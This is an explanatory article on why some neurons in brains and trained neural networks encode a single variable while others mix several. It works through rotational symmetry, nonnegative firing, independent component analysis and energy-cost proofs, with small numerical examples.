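# Why some neurons encode single variables and others mix many, in brains and artificial networks

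## What it means for a neuron to encode one variable

Neurons carry information in how active they are. A biological neuron fires electrical pulses at a rate that varies with what the animal perceives, remembers or does. A unit in an artificial neural network loosely imitates this by outputting a number. In both brains and trained networks, some neurons' activity varies with one quantity that a person can name, while other neurons' activity varies with a mixture of several.

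The best-known examples of neurons that encode one variable come from research on vision and navigation. *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) described cells that fire for an edge at a particular orientation. *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) described the grid cell, which fires when the animal is at any vertex of a lattice of equilateral triangles covering the floor. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and flexible behaviour, are hard to describe this way. One such cell may fire for a certain picture, at a rate that also depends on the current task rule and the choice the animal is about to make.

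Neurons that encode one variable and neurons that mix several can occur in the same brain area. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes recordings from the prefrontal cortex of primates that compared two numbers. Some neurons were selective only for number, some only for the order of the numbers, and some only for the decision. Others responded to number and decision in various combinations.

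### Terms, with two neurons and two variables

A source variable is one of the underlying quantities that a network must represent, such as the animal's position or the location of a reward. A neuron's tuning is how its activity depends on the source variables. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) calls a neuron modular if its activity depends on at most one source variable. A representation is modular when all its neurons are. The tuning can have any shape. A grid cell, for example, fires in many separate places but is still modular if its firing depends only on position. A mixed-selective neuron's activity depends on two or more source variables. Machine-learning papers often call such a unit "polysemantic".

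A small example makes the terms exact. It uses photographs of animals, a case taken from Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*. Let s₁ be the animal (0 for a cow, 1 for a camel) and s₂ the ground it stands on (0 for grass, 1 for sand). Two neurons with activities z₁ and z₂ can represent the pair in a modular way:

z₁ = s₁,  z₂ = s₂

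They can also represent it with two mixed-selective neurons:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/2,  z₂ = (1 − s₁ + s₂)/2

The constant in the last equation keeps z₂ from falling below zero, since a firing rate cannot be negative.

| Photograph | s₁, s₂ | Modular z₁, z₂ | Mixed z₁, z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, ½ |
| Cow on sand | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | ½, 1 |
| Camel on grass | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½, 0 |
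| Camel on sand | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, ½ |

Both neurons in the last column show linear mixed selectivity, because their activity exactly equals a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. A neuron shows nonlinear mixed selectivity when no such sum matches its activity. For example, a neuron with activity s₁ × s₂ is active only for a camel on sand. Under any weighted sum, the responses to "cow on grass" and "camel on sand" must add up to the same total as the responses to "cow on sand" and "camel on grass". For this neuron the totals are 1 and 0, so its selectivity is nonlinear. Real neurons can easily mix variables nonlinearly. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixed selectivity* that a cell does this if it adds up inputs carrying different variables and passes the sum through the usual curved relation between input current and firing rate.

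What other neurons can do with a code depends on how they read it. The simplest model is the linear readout, a downstream unit that takes a weighted sum of neural activities and may compare the result with a threshold. Reading the animal from the modular population takes one neuron, z₁. Reading it from the mixed population takes both:

s₁ = z₁ − z₂ + ½,  s₂ = z₁ + z₂ − ½

The linear readout recovers either variable perfectly from either population. Tye and colleagues state that, in general, pure selectivity (their term for modular tuning) and linear mixed selectivity are equivalent for a linear readout because the activity patterns have the same geometry. In a plot of z₂ against z₁, the four photographs lie at the corners of a square. Mixing rotates the square by 45 degrees and shrinks its sides from 1 to about 0.71. The smaller size would matter if the neurons were noisy, but without noise,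 larger readout weights compensate for it.

Experimenters don't know the equation for a recorded cell, so they estimate it. In the procedure that Tye and colleagues describe, they fit a regression that predicts the cell's firing rate from variables they have chosen. If only one variable has a coefficient significantly different from zero, the cell counts as pure, and if several do, it counts as linearly mixed. The experimenters then add products of the variables as predictors. If this significantly improves accuracy on held-out data, the cell counts as nonlinearly mixed.

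Whether a neuron counts as encoding one variable depends on which variables are listed. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed if these are two variables, but pure if praise is a single variable. This choice can greatly change how many units count as mixed. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports four types of mixed-selective unit in a recurrent network (one whose units feed back on each other over time) trained to judge colour or motion depending on a cue. About 11.6% of units responded to both context cues, 11.3% to both red and green, 21.8% to both directions of motion, and 21.6% to cues and stimuli together. Someone who treats rule, colour and motion as one variable each would count only the last group as clearly mixed.

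Papers also define "mixed selectivity" differently. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review, uses the term only for the nonlinear kind. Tye and colleagues include the linear kind but require the variables to be statistically independent, because if two variables always change together, a recording can't show which of them a cell follows. Dorrell and colleagues can't require independence because they study how dependence between the variables affects tuning.

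### Neuron, direction and cluster

Calling a brain area or a network "organised by variable" may mean that a variable has its own neuron, that it has its own direction in activity space, or that the neurons fall into clusters. A population can have one of these properties without the others.

Activity space has one axis per neuron, so each pattern of activity is a point. In the mixed population above, changing the cow into a camel moves the point by (½, −½), whatever the ground. Changing grass into sand moves it by (½, ½), whatever the animal. These two movements are at right angles (½ × ½ − ½ × ½ = 0), so each variable has its own direction, even though both variables affect both neurons. In the modular population, the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of which lies along one neuron's axis.

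*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* reviews an experiment that recorded prefrontal neurons while macaque monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of the same stimuli. Single neurons mixed signals for colour, motion and the monkey's choice, but the three were separable in the activity of the population.

Clusters are groups of neurons with similar responses. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain how clusters differ from directions using a table with one row per neuron and one column per experimental condition. Each column holds the whole population's response to one condition, and comparing columns gives the geometry of the code, including its directions. Each row holds one neuron's responses across all conditions. If the rows fall into distinct groups of similar responses, the representation is categorical.

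A categorical representation need not be modular. A population of fifty near-copies of the mixed neuron z₁ and fifty near-copies of the mixed neuron z₂ has two tight clusters but no modular neurons. Conversely, a population of cells that respond only to edge orientation, with preferred orientations spread evenly over all angles, is modular but has no clusters. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* reports response profiles that recur across about 20,000 neurons in the frontal cortex of mice, recorded in a task where the animals felt for an object with their whiskers and licked left or right. This is evidence of clusters, but it does not show whether each profile depends on only one variable.

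### Correlation and support

Much of the argument over why neurons encode one variable or mix many depends on how the source variables occur together in the world. Two properties of their joint distribution are easy to confuse. Roth and colleagues observe that photographs tend to show cows on grass and camels on sand, although a cow on sand is possible. The table gives three invented collections of 900 photographs.

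| | Independent | Correlated, every combination occurs | Correlated, one combination missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 225 | 405 | 400 |
| Cow on sand | 225 | 45 | 0 |
| Camel on grass | 225 | 45 | 100 |
| Camel on sand | 225 | 405 | 400 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Two variables are statistically independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other, that is, when p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁) p(s₂). The first collection meets this condition because half of all its photographs show sand, and so do half of those with a camel. In the middle collection, half of all photographs still show sand, but 90% of those with a camel do. Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relation, so it can miss other kinds of dependence. If s₁ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and s₂ is its square, the correlation is zero even though s₁ determines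 s₂.

The support is the set of joint values that occur, however rarely. It has four members in the first two collections and three in the last. The two correlated collections have the same correlation, 0.8, so the correlation does not determine whether a combination is missing.

Roth and colleagues call the support factorised when it contains every combination of the values that the variables take individually. Independent variables always have factorised support, but the middle collection shows that dependent variables can have it too. Wang and Jordan (2021) proved in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* that if no variable in a representation causally affects another, the variables have this same property, which they call independent support. The variables' joint support is a rectangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The result holds even when an unobserved common cause makes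 the variables correlated, as long as that cause doesn't rule out any combination of values.

Dorrell and colleagues use an even weaker property than factorised support, called range independence. Variables are range independent when every combination of their extreme values occurs, so the data reach every corner of the joint distribution. If each variable takes only two values, every combination is a corner, and the two properties are equivalent. Continuous variables can be range independent without having factorised support. For example, data that fill a square except for a hole in the middle reach all four corners but lack some combinations.

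Checking a support against data becomes harder as the number of variables grows. Twenty binary variables have 1,048,576 possible combinations of values, more than most datasets could cover. Roth and colleagues therefore require only that the support factorise for each pair of variables, and twenty variables form just 190 pairs.

Correlations between variables can also lead researchers to misclassify neurons. Suppose a neuron encodes only the ground, z = s₂, and a researcher shows it the middle collection but notes only the animal. The neuron's average activity is 0.1 for cows and 0.9 for camels, so it looks like a camel detector. Dorrell and colleagues produced a version of this error in a simulated network that tracked three objects with correlated positions. Each neuron encoded a single object, but when the analysis left out one object, the neurons encoding it appeared to mix the other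 two. They still expect that many of the cells reported as mixed in the entorhinal cortex really are.

### Why the question matters

Neuroscientists have long explained cells by labelling them, for example as "edge detectors" or "value neurons". Labelling a cell this way implies that it is close to modular, but the label can partly reflect the recording method. Liam Paninski, a statistician at Columbia University, argues in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that recording with a single electrode can miss quieter neighbouring cells that respond to a range of stimuli. His colleague Stefano Fusi goes further in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. He describes specialised neurons as exceptions and rejects the picture of the brain as a machine in which every gear has an exact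 purpose. If he is right, a list of labelled cells leaves out most of what a population encodes.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts, have the same problem. They could read a modular network one unit at a time, by finding the inputs that activate a unit and naming the variable those inputs have in common. This method fails in the mixed population above, because an activity of ½ in z₁ can mean either a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and only the difference z₁ − z₂ identifies the animal. In a network with thousands of units, the researcher would first have to find the combination of units that encodes the variable.

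### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why a neuron encodes one variable or mixes several. Firing uses energy and firing rates cannot be negative, so a network that limits its activity may favour one arrangement over the other. The arrangement may also depend on whether the source variables are statistically independent, or it may be enough that their extreme values occur in every combination. The task can matter too, because a linear readout can compute some functions of the variables only if certain neurons mix them nonlinearly. Finally, a network with fewer neurons than variables cannot give each variable its own neuron, and may represent them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Several of these causes can act on the same network at once.

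## Why a code cannot be rotated freely across neurons

In the photograph example, a linear readout recovers the animal and the ground equally well from the modular and the mixed population. If a network could use any such mixture without disadvantage, each neuron's tuning would be an accident of how the network developed, and recordings of single neurons would reveal little about what the population does. The problem can be stated exactly using a pure rotation of the modular code, without the shrinking in the earlier example.

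### What a rotation leaves unchanged

Turning the four points of the modular population by 45 degrees about the origin gives two new neurons:

z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

| Photograph | Modular z₁, z₂ | Rotated z₁′, z₂′ | Squared activity in either code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 1 |
| Camel on grass | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 |
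| Camel on sand | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 2 |

Both neurons now depend on both variables. The distance between the activity patterns for any two photographs is the same as before, and so is the total squared activity for each photograph. A linear readout still recovers the animal as (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2 and the ground as (z₂′ − z₁′)/√2. The squared weights of each readout add up to 1, as they did for the modular code.

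For any number of neurons, a rotation multiplies each activity pattern z by a matrix O for which OᵀO is the identity matrix. (This definition also includes mirror images and swaps of neurons.) The dot product of two patterns z and y stays the same, because (Oz)ᵀ(Oy) = zᵀOᵀOy = zᵀy. Lengths, distances and angles follow from dot products, so they stay the same too. A readout with weights w gives the same output after the rotation if its weights change to Ow, which have the same squared length as w.

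The connections inside a network can hide a rotation in the same way. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a two-layer network without nonlinear activation functions. Its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights. For a rotation matrix O, replacing W₁ with OW₁ and W₂ with W₂Oᵀ rotates the hidden layer but leaves the output unchanged for every input.

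A network has no privileged basis when nothing distinguishes its neurons' axes from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Single entries have no special meaning, but researchers can find a gender direction by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man".

### Why unlabelled data do not settle the matter

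Machine-learning researchers ran into the same ambiguity when they tried unsupervised disentanglement, which means training a network to recover source variables from unlabelled data, with one variable per unit. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data or the learning method.

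Their theorem states that if the source variables s are continuous and statistically independent, infinitely many invertible functions f turn them into new variables that each depend on all the old ones yet have the same joint distribution. Suppose the data are x = g(s). The same data would arise if the true variables were f(s) and the generating process first undid f and then applied g, so no method that uses only x can distinguish the two cases.

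The simplest case has two independent variables that each follow a standard bell curve. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A 45-degree rotation therefore produces two mixtures of the variables that are also independent and follow standard bell curves. For other distributions, the proof works by stretching each variable until it follows a bell curve, rotating the result and then undoing the stretching.

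A method can therefore recover the source variables only if it adds an assumption that favours some axes over others. The constraints described next add different assumptions of this kind.

### What breaks the symmetry

Firing rates cannot be negative, but in the rotated code z₁′ is −0.71 for a cow on sand. No other rotation of the modular code works either. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur, and O maps them to its two columns, so neither column may contain a negative number. Because the columns must also be at right angles, they cannot both be nonzero in the same row. This leaves only the original code and the code with the two neurons swapped.

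A network could still use the rotated code by adding 0.71 to z₁′, which removes the negative rate. But if all four photographs are equally common, this raises the average squared activity from 1 to 1.5. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, use the same two steps to explain why nonnegative firing and an energy penalty together favour modular neurons when two variables are independent and uniformly distributed. They note that the explanation holds only if the variables' joint distribution is close enough to a square.

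A penalty on squared activity cannot break rotational symmetry alone, since a rotation leaves squared length unchanged. Whittington and Dorrell state that every other form of regularisation, meaning a penalty on activity or weights, does break it. However, such a penalty need not favour the modular code. One example is the sum of the absolute activities. Over the four photographs, this comes to 4 for the modular code and 4.24 for the rotated one, so it favours the modular code. If both variables instead take the values −1 and 1, and negative activity is allowed, the penalty per photograph is 2 for the modular code but only 1.41 for the rotated code, because one of the rotated code's two neurons is silent in each photograph. This penalty favours patterns with few active neurons, so it recovers the source variables only if they are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero most of the time.

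Elementwise nonlinearities, which act on each neuron's input separately, also break the symmetry. The most common is the ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Applied to the inputs (1, −1), it gives (1, 0), which a 45-degree rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). If the rotation comes first, the inputs become (1.41, 0) and the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The results differ, so later weights cannot in general undo a rotation that came before the ReLU. The added assumption here is that functions that threshold the source variables one at a time are useful for solving the task.

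*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the influence of the nonlinearity by using activation functions that singled out directions other than the neurons' own axes. After training, the networks' activity patterns clustered only around the new directions, which is good evidence that the activation function determines which axes are special. But a special axis does not necessarily encode one variable. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines a privileged basis as one that favors features aligned with the neurons, and warns that features often don't align.

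A network designer can also restrict each unit to a few permitted values, which is called quantisation. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues gave each unit its own small set of values, which training could adjust. In the photograph example, each modular neuron needs two values and each rotated neuron needs three, so a limit of two rules out the rotated code but still allows some other mixtures. For example, a neuron that is active only for a cow on sand or a camel on grass also needs just two values, and together with z₂ it identifies all four photographs. However, recovering the animal from this pair takes a nonlinear function, so a strong penalty on the network's weights, which Hsu and colleagues also used, discourages such codes. Quantisation thus adds the assumption that each source variable takes a small number of values, which combine in a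 simple way to produce the data.

None of these constraints determines which neuron encodes which variable, because swapping two neurons leaves every penalty unchanged. According to Whittington and Dorrell, this last symmetry is broken by differences between neurons, such as their genetic type or the length of wiring they need. For example, the need to keep wiring short favours placing neurons with similar tuning close together.

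### When nonnegativity makes tuning curves unique

The argument from (1, 0) and (0, 1) applies to one small code. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, asked when nonnegativity fixes the tuning of a whole population. They work with the representational similarity matrix Q, which holds the dot product of the population's responses to every pair of conditions. For the four photographs, in the order of the table, both the modular and the rotated code have

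Q =
| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The average squared activity is the sum of the diagonal of Q divided by the number of conditions, here 4/4 = 1. The smallest squared readout weights that recover the required outputs also depend only on Q. With enough neurons, minimising these quantities is a convex problem in Q, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall. The problem is not convex in the neurons' activities, because averaging two equally good codes that differ by a swap of neurons can give a code that no longer works.

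Any two populations with the same Q differ only by a rotation. Q therefore determines the tuning of single neurons, up to the order of the neurons, if every rotation other than a reordering would make some firing rate negative. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington proved that this holds when the tuning curves are "different enough".

With two neurons, all activity patterns lie in the quarter of the plane where both rates are zero or positive. If the patterns span less than a right angle as seen from the origin, they can be rotated somewhat without making either rate negative. For example, suppose the two neurons of the modular code each fire at an extra baseline rate of 1. The patterns then lie in a square with opposite corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2). They span about 37 degrees, so the code can rotate by up to about 27 degrees in either direction. To prevent any such rotation, each neuron must sometimes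 fire while the other is silent.

For larger populations, the theorem uses an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that is centred on the neurons' mean rates and just touches zero for every neuron. Its tilt can vary. The tuning curves are different enough if the convex hull of the activity patterns, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, contains such an ellipse. A second, more technical condition limits where the two shapes may touch. Each neuron must therefore be silent in some condition and reach at least twice its mean rate in another. The modular code meets these requirements when the photographs are equally common, because its hull is a square with sides of length 1 and a circle of radius ½ fits exactly inside.

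The paper applies the test to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. Two simulated place cells on a line passed when their firing fields were far enough apart. When the fields overlapped too much, a rotation produced two differently shaped tuning curves with the same Q. Two grid cells from different grid modules (groups of cells that share the same lattice spacing and orientation) passed unless one module's spatial frequency was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's.

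The theorem gives a sufficient condition, which Dorrell, Latham and Whittington conjecture may also be necessary. The rotated code with 0.71 added to z₁′ seems to be a counterexample. Its four patterns form a diamond that touches each zero line at one point. The only ellipse that could touch both lines at those points is a circle of radius 0.71, which does not fit inside the diamond because the diamond's sides are only 0.5 from the centre. The code therefore does not meet the condition, yet no rotation other than a swap keeps both rates nonnegative, because each neuron sometimes fires alone.

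This example also shows that tuning can be unique without being modular. Both neurons mix the animal with the ground, yet given their Q, their tuning is as fixed as that of the modular pair. Whether the best Q belongs to a modular code is a separate question, which the same paper answers for one kind of network in another theorem.

The result also applies only to populations that are exactly optimal for a known cost function. It does not establish how far tuning could vary in a population that is only close to optimal. The convexity argument requires more neurons than conditions, unless the best solution happens to need only a few neurons. Checking mathematical conditions of this kind is also often computationally intractable for large populations.

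### Measurements in brains and trained networks

If neural axes were arbitrary, two brains or two separately trained networks could encode the same information without having similar neurons. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this on recordings from several brain systems and on convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks that handled the same sense. Their results also indicate that these axes require fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring than the alternatives.

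De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the method to 12 language models from six families. They recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a model reads and adds to. For every unit in a target system, they used one set of sentences to find the model unit whose activity correlated best with it, then measured the pair's correlation on other sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the model's activity. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference on average.

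| Target | Mean correlation, original axes | Mean correlation, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units in another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Human brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Human brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models, and for all 12 models in both brain comparisons. They also matched linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, better in 9 to 12 of the models, depending on the feature. The brain data come from functional MRI, which pools the activity of a great many neurons in each measurement, so the two brain comparisons cannot show that single biological neurons have matching tuning.

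De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best-matching rotation. It matched better than the original axes for every model and target, so they call the axes "partially canonical". In their comparison, the original axes come much closer to this optimum in sensory cortex and convolutional networks. They suggest that language may need more mixing because the same units must carry grammar, word meaning and reasoning at once, but they did not test this. They also point out that an axis can be privileged without encoding only one feature, as long as it carries more information about the target than a random direction does.

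Most of the preference for the original axes develops during training. In models of five sizes, the difference in correlation between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which is not reliably different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. This needs explaining because no elementwise nonlinearity acts directly on the residual stream. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives privileged axes from the constraints of the task, but as de Varda and colleagues read the theory, it relies on elementwise nonlinearities and so does not predict privileged axes in the residual stream. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones. Another is that the residual stream gets its tuning from the ReLU-like units that write to it.

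It is harder to establish whether particular axes improve performance. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks to classify small photographs, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for differing from them. At every layer tested, the networks trained to match were significantly more accurate, and the gap grew in deeper layers. However, the alignment measure depends on the geometry of the whole population as well as the tuning of single units, so the less accurate networks may have had a worse geometry as well as different axes.

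## Statistical independence as a cause of single-variable neurons

Nonnegative firing can determine a population's tuning without making it modular, so it doesn't explain why a modular code would be best. The oldest explanation is that when the source variables in the world are statistically independent, the best code may represent them in separate neurons.

### From redundancy to independent components

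Barlow (1961) proposed that sensory pathways recode their input to reduce its redundancy. In Claude Shannon's information theory, where the term comes from, redundancy is the gap between the most information a set of signals could carry and the information it does carry. It arises when some signals are more common than others, or when one signal helps predict another.

In the correlated collection of photographs in which every combination occurs, 90% of camels stand on sand and 90% of cows on grass. One neuron for the animal and one for the ground could together carry 2 bits per photograph, but this correlation reduces the total to 1.47. If the second neuron instead fires only when the animal is on its unusual ground, it fires for 10% of photographs of either animal. The two neurons are then statistically independent, and together they still identify the animal and ground in every photograph.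 The 0.53 bits of redundancy now come from the low firing frequency of one neuron, which is easy to detect, rather than from a relation between two neurons, which is hard to detect. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, recommended this kind of recoding, from hidden redundancy to obvious redundancy.

Neurons can be independent even when one of them is mixed-selective, so making neurons independent is a different goal from making them modular. A modular code has independent neurons only when the source variables are independent.

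By 2001 Barlow had given up the compression part of his hypothesis. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, but the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons, so the cortex does not seem to minimize the number of neurons it uses. Compressed codes also keep many neurons active at once, which makes it hard to learn how often an event happens, because the neurons that fire for it also fire for other events. In a simple model Barlow describes, counting R different inputs efficiently takes about R neurons, although log₂R neurons could tell the inputs apart. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 1,000 neurons instead of 10. He therefore came to favour codes with little overlap between inputs that the brain must distinguish. This does not lead to modular neurons either, because a neuron that fires only for a camel on sand overlaps with nothing else but still mixes two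 variables.

Independent component analysis (ICA) made the search for independent signals into a mathematical problem. It assumes that the measurements x are weighted sums of independent sources s:

x = As

Here A is an unknown mixing matrix, and there are at least as many measurements as sources. The sources could be voices in a room, and the measurements could be recordings from several microphones. *Redundancy Reduction and Independent Component Analysis* notes that for such mixtures, building a code with independent outputs is equivalent to recovering the sources.

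This equivalence rests on a theorem by Pierre Comon, which *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates. Two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both sums follows a bell curve. Except in that case, a linear transformation of the data with independent outputs must return the original sources, up to their order and scale. For example, suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are uncorrelated, but when the first is at its maximum, both variables equal 1 and the second must be zero. ICA can reject these mixtures because they are dependent.

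Independent component analysis (ICA) has had some success in predicting the tuning of real neurons. When researchers apply it to patches of natural images, it produces small, oriented filters like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. According to *Linking V1 receptive field properties to optimal coding principles*, methods that remove only correlations do not produce such filters.

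The guarantee does not hold for nonlinear mixtures in general. With extra assumptions, nonlinear versions of ICA can recover the sources, but often only up to a linear transformation. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) points out that such theories generally predict mixed selectivity, and that versions that use how signals persist over time do better. ICA also allows negative outputs, but firing rates can't be negative.

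### Sources that cannot be negative

Plumbley (2002), in *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis*, showed that source recovery becomes simpler when the sources are known to be nonnegative. His result has three conditions. The sources must be independent, they must never be negative, and each must be "well grounded", meaning that it falls below any positive threshold δ, however small, with some probability:

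P(sᵢ < δ) > 0 for every δ > 0

Under these conditions the method recovers every source, up to order and scale. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017) describes its two steps. The first applies a linear filter F that makes the outputs uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. It doesn't subtract the mean, because that would hide where zero was. If the sources are also scaled to a variance of 1, the covariance of the outputs is (FA)(FA)ᵀ, where A is the mixing matrix. This equals the identity matrix, so mixing and filtering together amount to a rotation. The second step searches for a further rotation that makes every output nonnegative.

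Plumbley proved that the outputs must then be the sources in some order. Suppose, for example, that one output is still the mixture (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Because s₁ comes arbitrarily close to zero and is independent of s₂, there are moments when s₁ is nearly zero and s₂ is not, which makes the output negative. Any rotation other than a reordering has at least one negative weight, so some output will eventually fall below zero. The argument fails if the sources are not well-grounded, as with the two neurons with an extra baseline rate of 1, whose code could rotate by up to 27 degrees.

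In this argument, independence only guarantees that one source is sometimes near zero while another is well above it. Pehlevan and colleagues assumed only that the sources were uncorrelated when they turned the method into a neural network with local learning rules, in which each connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. They add that it is hard to show in general that the solution is unique.

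Plumbley's result is about how to recover sources and doesn't explain why a brain would end up with modular neurons. It also excludes variables that can be negative, such as the distance east or west of a landmark. A neuron can represent such a variable by adding a constant to its firing rate, but the extra firing uses energy.

### The energy argument

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, built a theory on that cost. They considered independent source variables with a mean of zero, a common variance σ² and values between −a and a. The neurons encode them linearly:

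z = Ms + b

M is a matrix of weights and b holds one constant offset per neuron. Firing rates must be nonnegative, and the best code has the least activity energy, the average of z₁² + z₂² + … over all neurons.

If the only requirement is to minimize energy, the best code is complete silence, which carries no information. Whittington and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the total variance of the neurons' activity at a value above zero. They proved that, with this constraint added, every code that uses the least energy is modular.

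The proof compares the offsets that different neurons need. Consider a mixed neuron with positive weights:

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b

The average of its squared activity is its variance plus its squared mean. Since the source variables average zero, the mean is b, and the neuron's energy is

w₁²σ² + w₂²σ² + b²

To save energy, b should be just large enough to prevent a negative rate. The first term can fall as low as −b₁, where b₁ = w₁a, and the second as low as −b₂, where b₂ = w₂a. Because the variables are independent, both terms sometimes reach or come close to their minimums at the same time, so the mixed neuron needs b = b₁ + b₂.

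Now split the neuron in two, w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. The total variance is the same, but the squared offsets add up to b₁² + b₂² instead of

(b₁ + b₂)² = b₁² + b₂² + 2b₁b₂

The mixed neuron therefore costs an extra 2b₁b₂, which is above zero whenever both weights are.

For a numerical example, let both variables be spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that a = 1 and σ² = 1/3. A single mixed neuron can't encode two variables, so the fair comparison is between two pairs:

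| Neuron | Variance | Squared offset | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: 3s₁ + 4s₂ + 7 | 8.33 | 49 | 57.33 |
| Mixed: 4s₁ − 3s₂ + 7 | 8.33 | 49 | 57.33 |
| Modular: 5s₁ + 5 | 8.33 | 25 | 33.33 |
| Modular: 5s₂ + 5 | 8.33 | 25 | 33.33 |

Both pairs have the same total variance, and a linear readout needs weights of the same total squared size to recover the variables from either pair. The mixed pair uses 114.67 units of energy and the modular pair uses 66.67. Each of the two mixed neurons accounts for 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 units of the 48-unit difference.

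For any number of neurons and variables, the same steps give

energy = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

Here Mⱼₖ is the weight of variable k in neuron j. The first term is fixed. The second adds up products of weights within each neuron, and it is zero only if no neuron has two nonzero weights.

The variance constraint is a weak proxy for carrying information, because a population could meet it with one active neuron that encodes only one variable. A second theorem instead requires a linear readout to reproduce the data exactly, with a fixed total for its squared weights. Without this fixed total, a network could halve every firing rate, double every readout weight and cut its energy to a quarter. Under this requirement, the code with the least energy is modular and represents every variable.

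The second theorem also requires the variables to affect the data equally strongly and in directions at right angles to each other. Whittington and colleagues show that a random mixture approaches this condition when there are many more measurements than variables. When two variables change the data in similar directions, the penalty on weights favours encoding them in similar directions too. Dorrell and colleagues found in *Convex Efficient Coding* that this can make the best code mix variables it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

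### A gap in the published proof

The published version of the second theorem did not require the code to be linear. Jacob Zavatone-Veth noticed that its proof was wrong, and in a 2026 correction Whittington and colleagues added the requirement and gave a counterexample to the original claim.

This example uses the two variables from the table and their mixtures u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Four neurons fire in proportion to the positive parts of u, −u, v and −v, with no offsets. A readout recovers u by subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's, and v in the same way from the other pair. Only one neuron in each pair is active at a time, so the total squared activity is u² + v², which averages 2/3. The best linear code with the same sum of squared readout weights averages 4/3. Whittington and colleagues proved that 2/3 is the minimum for any nonnegative code with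 this sum, and this code reaches it even though all four neurons mix both variables.

A modular code can also split each variable into a positive and a negative half. Four neurons that fire for the positive parts of s₁, −s₁, s₂ and −s₂ have a total squared activity of s₁² + s₂², which averages 2/3, the same as for the mixed code, and the readout penalty is also the same. Splitting the variables removes the offsets, so in this example modular neurons have no advantage over mixed ones.

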